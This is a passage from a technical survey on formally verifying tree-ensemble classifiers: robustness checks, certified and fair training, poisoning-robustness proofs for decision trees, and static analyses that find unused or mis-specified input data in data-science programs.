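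The number and depth of the trees are also a poor guide to how long verification takes. Silva took 6 seconds for 75 boosted trees of depth 10 on MNIST, but almost seven hours for 30 boosted trees of depth 7 on Sensorless, a dataset of measurements from electric motors. VoTE's results vary even more. For 50 boosted trees of depth 10 on MNIST, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reported 16.0% robustness in 23,292 seconds. Ranzato and Zanella trained an ensemble of the same size, ran VoTE on it and got 92.4% in 5 seconds. Both ensembles were about 95% accurate. The training settings may explain the gap, since Ranzato and Zanella kept the default learning rate, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised in their earlier paper.

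Random forests did badly on MNIST. A forest of 50 trees with depth 25 was robust on only about 43% of the test images when each pixel could change by one grey level. Silva left only 3% of the images undecided, so the low figure is due to the forest rather than the verifier. SAVer proved an RBF SVM robust on every correctly classified image tested, even with changes of about eight grey levels.

Trees come closer than most models to meeting the avionics requirement on rounding. Comparing a feature with a threshold involves no rounding, so only adding the trees' outputs can introduce a rounding error. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani designed VoTE to add the outputs as 32-bit numbers and in the same order, as the two libraries that trained their models do. A library that divides each output before adding could give slightly different results, so VoTE would have to be changed to match it.

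### Attacks written as programs

All these verifiers assume that the attacker can choose any input in a box, but real attackers may have more complicated options. For example, a spammer might be able to add links only to messages that are already long, or might have a budget to divide among several kinds of change.

In *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020) let users write the attacker as a program. They turn the tree into a program too, with an if-statement for each test, and put the attacker's program before it. An ordinary program analyser can then check which classes the combined program can output.

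This approach gives up completeness, so it can fail to prove that a robust ensemble is robust. Program analysers often merge the results of two branches before continuing, which can lose information. Suppose an analyser that uses polyhedra does this after Tree 1 in the two-tree example. It has to cover two flat segments, one at +2 and one at −0.5, with a single convex shape. At x = 0.4 this shape includes outputs as low as about 1.17, although Tree 1 outputs 2 there. Adding Tree 2's −1.5 gives a lower bound of about −0.33. This is much better than the quick check's −2, but it is still negative, so the analyser can't prove robustness and raises a false alarm.

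### Ensembles designed for verification

Another way around the NP-completeness result is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) do this in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* with a "large-spread" condition, which requires thresholds for the same feature in different trees to be more than 2δ apart.

An attacker who can move a feature by δ in either direction covers a range of width 2δ. Under the large-spread condition, this range can't include thresholds from two trees. Each feature can therefore help to attack only one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict. The two-tree example breaks the condition because its thresholds are 0.2 apart and its region, with x = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, is 0.4 wide. It would satisfy the condition with δ = 0.09.

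If the trees decide by majority vote and the attacker's perturbation is bounded in L∞ distance, the verifier counts the trees that an attack can make misclassify the input. The ensemble is robust if they are a minority. For other distances, the verifier takes the smallest perturbations that would make a majority of the trees misclassify the input and checks whether their combined size is within the attacker's limit. Both checks are exact, and their running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

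Training a large-spread forest is harder. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, and in the forests that Calzavara and colleagues tried, any two trees broke the condition. Their algorithm therefore picks trees with few conflicts and pushes the conflicting thresholds apart, but it can fail if too many thresholds conflict.

They compared ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees with depth 6. The table gives their results for the largest perturbations they tried (0.0006 for Webspam and 0.015 for the other datasets). The robustness columns count only images or files that the forest also classified correctly.

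| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The verifier CARVE checked the whole MNIST test set in 129 seconds. The verifier Silva, run on the ordinary forest with a limit of two minutes per image, took 22,220 seconds and left 168 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes resolved only two of those images.

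Accuracy doesn't fall on MNIST, but on REWEMA the error rate rises from 2% to 12%. Calzavara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable, though this is a large increase for a malware detector. The user also has to choose δ before training, and the fast method doesn't apply to larger perturbations that break the condition.

Boosted trees need a different algorithm because their outputs vary in size. An attacker may have to choose between a small change with little effect and a larger one with more. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that the attacker doesn't face this choice in L∞ regions, where changing one feature doesn't limit changes to the others. The verifier can take the worst reachable leaf in each tree and add up the outputs. This quick check failed in the two-tree example, but under the large-spread condition it is exact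 and takes linear time.

For distances that add up changes across features, verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread boosted trees. The attacker's problem then resembles the knapsack problem, where each possible attack has a size (how much it changes the input) and a gain. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with dynamic programming, which is fast if the sizes are small whole numbers.

### Properties of the whole input space

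Local robustness can be proved with little computation for large-spread ensembles, but Urban and Miné wanted global properties. Local robustness can't simply be required at every input, because a classifier with more than one class has a boundary between classes, and inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. A global property must therefore allow for such boundaries.

Before the review appeared, VoTE could already prove that an ensemble's outputs stay within a stated range for every possible input. This is useful for checking that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are sensible.

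Sensitivity, which Ahmad and colleagues studied for tree ensembles, is a more demanding property. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as sensitive to a chosen set of features if changing them by any amount can alter its decision. If the chosen feature is gender, a proof of insensitivity means that no two applicants who differ only in gender get different decisions. Decision boundaries in the other features don't violate this property, because the two applicants have the same values for those features. Pal and colleagues checked this kind of fairness for SVMs one person at a time, whereas a global proof would cover people who are in no dataset. Of the properties studied for trees, this one is closest to what the review called for, and it matches a fairness property that Urban had already verified for small neural networks.

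Chandra and colleagues propose a different global property, the absence of "glitches". A glitch occurs when a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. They give the example of a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Formally, take three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature, in increasing order, where f(x) is either above both other outputs or below both. They form a glitch of size α if

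min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α.

The two-tree ensemble's score has a glitch, rising from 0.5 to 3 and then falling back to 0.5. Each jump is 2.5, and the three inputs can lie within a distance just over 0.2, so the glitch's size is almost 12.5. The class still doesn't change for inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, so the ensemble is locally robust there.

Glitches are worth looking for because many failures of local robustness are harmless. On one published model, Chandra and colleagues found 258 failures around 2,200 test inputs. In 35 cases, the training data near the input also contained both classes, so a boundary was expected there. In another 86, there was too little data nearby to judge. Glitches are rarer and more suspicious. In a breast cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased, and three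 oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, passes the problem to a MILP or SMT solver. In most cases it finished within about an hour and a half on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees with depth 8, and it found glitches in almost every model they examined. A proof that a model has no glitches above a given size would hold for the entire input space, so it would have the global scope that Urban and Miné ask for. It would not replace a robustness proof, because a model whose score only rises with each feature has no glitches, but an attacker may still be able to push an input across its decision boundary with a tiny change.

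## Checking the training process and the preparation of data

A verifier can show that a finished model isn't robust, but somebody then has to train a better one. The formal work on training that Urban and Miné found aimed only to produce more robust models. Data preparation poses a different problem, because a mistake there can produce a model that looks normal.

### Training against the worst case

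Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise the loss L, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. Robust training minimises the worst loss in each example's perturbation region:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max { L(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) : x′ in P(xᵢ) }

Here f(x′; θ) is the model's output for an altered input x′, and yᵢ is the correct label. Finding the exact maximum usually takes too long, so training methods estimate it. Adversarial training uses a quick attack that may miss the worst input, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss across the whole region.

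The two-tree ensemble from the previous section shows how far apart these bounds can be. Suppose the correct label is +1 and the loss is e⁻ˢ, where s is the sum of the trees' outputs. The lowest sum an attacker can reach is 0.5, so the worst loss is 0.61. An attack that tries only x = 0.5 finds a sum of 3, which gives a lower bound of 0.05. The quick check adds up each tree's lowest output to get a sum of −2, which gives an upper bound of 7.39. Since a loss below 1 means the class is correct, an upper bound below 1 would prove robustness. A low lower bound would not, because the attack may have missed an input with a higher loss.

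According to Urban and Miné, certified training aims to guarantee robustness on all training inputs. In practice, the guarantee covers only the training inputs whose upper bound ends up low enough, and any new input needs a separate check.

### Boosted stumps and trees

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that training can use the exact worst loss for boosted decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump tests only one feature, so the program can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results. For each feature, it sorts the thresholds and checks each interval they form. Both trees in the two-tree example are stumps, so this method would check three intervals and find the exact minimum of 0.5. For T stumps, the time grows in proportion to T log T.

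Training adds one stump at a time. For each feature and candidate threshold, the program looks for the two output values that minimise the total worst-case loss. This loss is a convex function of the two values, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The program then keeps the feature and threshold that give the lowest loss.

Finding the exact worst loss is NP-hard for ensembles of deeper trees, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the quick check as their upper bound. They also prune each new tree so that adding it always lowers the bound. Although the quick check fails on the two-tree example, it works well on trees trained to minimise its bound. On eight two-class datasets, it overestimated the error under attack by at most half a percentage point for these trees and by up to ten points for ordinary trees. Training large-spread ensembles likewise makes a simple verifier accurate.

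The training changes where the trees' thresholds lie. On MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6, with δ = 0.3, almost all thresholds in the certified trees lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, so an attacker can rarely push one across such a threshold. Ordinary trees often split very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change can push a pixel across.

The table gives some of their results for trees of depth 4. Each cell shows the error rate on unaltered test inputs, followed by the error rate when an attacker can make the worst allowed change.

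| Dataset | δ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.0% / 27.0% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% / 89.6% | 2.3% / 15.1% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% / 99.8% | 5.5% / 14.1% | 3.6% / 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 and roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9% / 6.0% | 1.0% / 8.4% | 2.6% / 4.7% |

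For these trees, certified training had lower error under attack than adversarial training on all eight datasets, and lower ordinary error on five. Urban and Miné write that certified training gives significantly lower accuracy than adversarial training, which was the usual finding for neural networks but doesn't hold here. The adversarial training used a simple random search with ten iterations, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap. Training for robustness still tended to raise ordinary error, which was lower with ordinary training on six datasets.

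Certified training also takes longer. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method with several others on six datasets. On a fraud detection dataset, an ordinary random forest trained in 0.3 seconds and was 77% accurate, but 10% under attack. The boosting method reached 78% on both measures but took 47 minutes. Groot, a newer method that accounts for the attacker when choosing each split, trained in 2.5 seconds and was 77% accurate, and 76% under attack. Across the six datasets, the boosting method took between 27 and about 1,100 times as long as Groot.

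Gerlach and colleagues verified every model with an exact MILP method after training, so tree ensembles of this size don't need certified training to get a guarantee. Certified training can still save time later, since the boosted models were often faster to verify than the forests, by up to a factor of ten. Robust training isn't always worthwhile. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the ordinary forest's accuracy fell only from 85% to 84% under attack.

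### Training for fairness

Urban and Miné write that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had yet explored goals beyond robust training. Two papers missing from their reference list cast doubt on this. One is *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, which Urban published with Ranzato and Zanella in January 2021. It is a modest exception, because individual fairness is local robustness with a perturbation region made up of similar people.

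Their method uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of 32 trees. The algorithm combines two trees by replacing a random branch of one with a branch of the other, and it mutates trees by growing or pruning them. It scores each tree by a weighted sum of its accuracy and fairness on the training set, using the verifier Silva to compute the fairness. The method differs from adversarial and certified training because Silva decides each case exactly.

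On five datasets, the fair trees treated 90.6% of test individuals fairly on average, against 46.7% for random forests. Two people counted as similar if they differed only in a sensitive attribute such as race or gender, or only slightly in certain numerical features. The fair trees were less accurate, averaging 74.9% against 78.4% for the forests. The forests had between about 1,400 and 2.6 million leaves, while no fair tree had more than 84.

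Some of this fairness comes from trees that hardly distinguish between people. On German Credit, a dataset of good and bad credit risks, the fair tree has two leaves and a fairness score of 99.5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, is 52.5%, barely better than the 50% that a constant answer would get. Tree size also explains part of the fairness elsewhere. When Ranzato, Urban and Zanella trained ordinary single trees with the depth and minimum leaf size of the fair ones, average fairness rose from 52% to 70% and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

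### Proofs about poisoned training data

The other missing paper is a much clearer exception. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, verify the learning algorithm itself. They consider data poisoning in which an attacker adds up to n examples to the training set T. Nobody knows which examples are malicious, so the clean training set could be T or any set left after removing up to n examples:

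Δₙ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n }

A prediction for an input x is robust to poisoning if training on any set in Δₙ(T) gives a tree that assigns x the same class. With 1,000 examples, there are 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 possible training sets for n = 2 and about 10²³ for n = 10.

Their tool, Antidote, covers all these sets in one abstract run. It starts from the pair ⟨T, n⟩, which represents T with up to n examples missing. A tree learner chooses its splits by counting how many examples of each class fall on each side. Removing up to n examples lowers each count by at most n, so Antidote can calculate an interval for the score of every possible split. It builds only the path that x takes through the tree, because the other branches can't affect the prediction.

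Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 examples, each a number with a colour. The best split is x ≤ 10, which puts seven white examples and two black ones on the left and four black ones on the right. It remains a best split whichever two examples are missing. An input of 5 goes left, where the share of white examples is 7/9. Removing the two black examples would raise the share to 1, and removing two white ones would lower it to 5/7. White always has a majority, so the prediction is white for all 92 possible training sets.

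Antidote loses precision when the intervals for several splits overlap. Any of those splits might be the best one, so Antidote has to follow them all. In one of the paper's examples, the input is x = 4, one training example may be missing, and x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 are both candidates. The input then ends up with one of two groups of five training examples, which share only one example. A single pair that covers both groups has to include all nine examples and allow up to five to be missing, which is usually too imprecise to prove anything. A more precise version of Antidote keeps the possibilities separate but needs more time and memory.

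The main tests used about 13,000 MNIST images of ones and sevens. With trees of depth 2 and up to 64 malicious examples, about 0.5% of the training set, Antidote proved 38 of 100 predictions robust. Each proof took 13 minutes on average and covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ training sets. The method is incomplete, so the other 62 predictions may also be robust. At depth 3, the more precise version of Antidote timed out on all of these images, even with 0.05% poisoning. On images simplified to black and white pixels, it proved 52 predictions robust at depth 3 with 64 malicious examples, while the version that needs less computation proved 15.

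Urban and Miné ask for ways to verify how a model's behaviour on chosen inputs develops during training. Antidote had already done something close to this for single inputs and small trees. Urban and Miné also propose constraining training so that a model has a required property or is easier to verify. The fair trees are an early example of training for a required property, though the genetic algorithm rewards fairness without enforcing it. The large-spread condition, which Calzavara and colleagues published two years after the review, does constrain training, and it makes verification much faster.

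### Input data that a program ignores

Poisoning needs an attacker, but a programmer can also spoil the data by accident. Somebody will fix a data preparation script that crashes, but if the script silently drops a column or a group of records, the pipeline still produces a model or a statistic that may look plausible. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Data Science*, calls such errors "insidious silent bugs".

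In a well-known case from economics, politicians debating austerity widely cited a 2010 paper on public debt and growth by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper used data from 44 countries, but other economists later found that a programming error had left out five of them, as Ferreira recounts in a summary of his University of Lisbon thesis.

In *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (2018), Urban and Müller developed an analysis that looks for errors of this kind. They define an input i as unused if changing it never changes which outcomes are possible. More exactly, for any run of the program and any other value v that i could have, there must be another run that starts with i = v, has the same values for all other inputs, and leads to the same outcome.

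A program's outcome is either its final result or the fact that it never finishes. For example, a program might loop forever if b is false and otherwise print a. Here b is a used input because it determines whether the program finishes, and non-termination counts as an outcome. If only finished runs counted, b would seem irrelevant, because all finished runs with the same a print the same thing.

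The following script should approve an application only if two yes-or-no values, a and b, are both true. The programmer copied the fourth line to make the fifth and forgot to change a to b.

```
a = read()
b = read()
ok = True
if not a: ok = False
if not a: ok = False
print(ok)
```

The script runs without errors and is often right. An analysis can find the mistake by working backwards from the output and marking every variable whose value matters:

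1. The last line prints ok, so the analysis marks ok.
2. The fifth line may change ok, and a decides whether it does, so the analysis marks a. It keeps ok marked because the old value survives if a is true.
3. The fourth line has the same effect.
4. The third line overwrites ok, so earlier values of ok don't matter and the analysis removes its mark.
5. The second line reads b, which has no mark, so the analysis reports b as unused.
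6. The first line reads a, which has a mark, so a counts as used.

A simple search for variables that never appear again in the code would also catch this slip, but it would miss others, such as the line "if not english: english = False" in Urban and Müller's own example. There the programmer meant to change the result but changed the input instead. The code reads english only to decide whether to change it, and no later line needs its value. The backward analysis therefore leaves english unmarked.

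Proving that an input is unused requires more care than proving robustness. Abstract interpretation normally considers some runs that can't happen. This is safe for robustness, because extra runs can only make a proof fail. But when the goal is to prove an input unused, an extra run could supply the missing match between two values of that input and make it look unused when it is used. Urban and Müller avoid this by first grouping the runs by outcome and then overestimating which inputs may matter. Every input the analysis reports as unused is then really unused, but it can miss some unused inputs. For example, it might count b as used in the expression "b or not b", which is always true.

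A report doesn't prove that there is a bug, since a programmer may ignore a column on purpose, and a program that produces no reports may still use its data incorrectly. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) address part of this problem by measuring how much each input affects the outcome. Programmers can compare the result with their expectations, which may reveal an input that the program uses but gives far too little weight.

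Urban and Müller built their analysis into Lyra, a research prototype for a subset of Python. Ferreira later implemented the analysis for Infer, Facebook's analyser for Java, C, C++ and Objective-C, and found that his prototype could identify the errors in the benchmark that earlier work had used.

### What a program assumes about its data

Sometimes a correct program is given a data file that contains errors. *What Programs Want* (Urban, 2020) presents an analysis that infers a program's assumptions about its input. This is the unpublished analysis that the review mentions.

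Her main example is a program that calculates students' grade averages. For each student, the program reads a name, the number of classes and then one grade per class. It converts the grades from A to F into numbers, adds them up and divides by the number of classes. Suppose a student, Emma, has an A and an F, worth 4 and 0, but the file lists her number of classes as 1 instead of 2. The program reads only the A and reports an average of 4.0 instead of 2.0, with no error message.

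The analysis again works backwards, this time building a description of the file. It starts at the end of the program, where no data should be left to read. Looking up a grade in the conversion table requires the grade to be A, B, C, D or F. The loop repeats this requirement once per class, and the division requires the number of classes to be nonzero. When the analysis reaches the line that reads this number, it adds the number to the description, which now requires a number k followed by exactly k grades. Emma's record has the number 1 followed by two grades, so it doesn't match.

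These assumptions are necessary conditions. If a file violates one, the program will certainly fail or compute something wrong, but a file that satisfies them all may still contain errors. For instance, if Emma's F should have been a B, the analysis can't detect the mistake. Astrée is designed the opposite way and raises some false alarms. Urban argues that data scientists would rather miss some errors than deal with many false alarms. That is reasonable for throwaway scripts, but a safety-critical pipeline would need further checks.

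The approach generally infers nothing about data read in a "while" loop, because it can't determine how many records the loop will read. Lyra also didn't support programs that define their own classes. Urban demonstrates the analysis on the grade calculator, two solutions to programming contests and part of a script that prepares census data, where it finds the eight employment categories that the code can handle. These examples show what the analysis can express, but they don't measure how many errors it would find in everyday use.

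Urban and Miné propose inferring more informative assumptions and using them to generate data-cleaning code that is provably safe. They also want tools that trace where data came from and detect records that a program reuses or duplicates by accident. Duplicates can cause data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. If the same record is in both sets, the model can score well by memorising it, so its test score overstates how well it will do on new data. Urban later worked with Filip Drobnjaković and Pavle Subotić on a static analysis that looks for leakage in data science notebooks.
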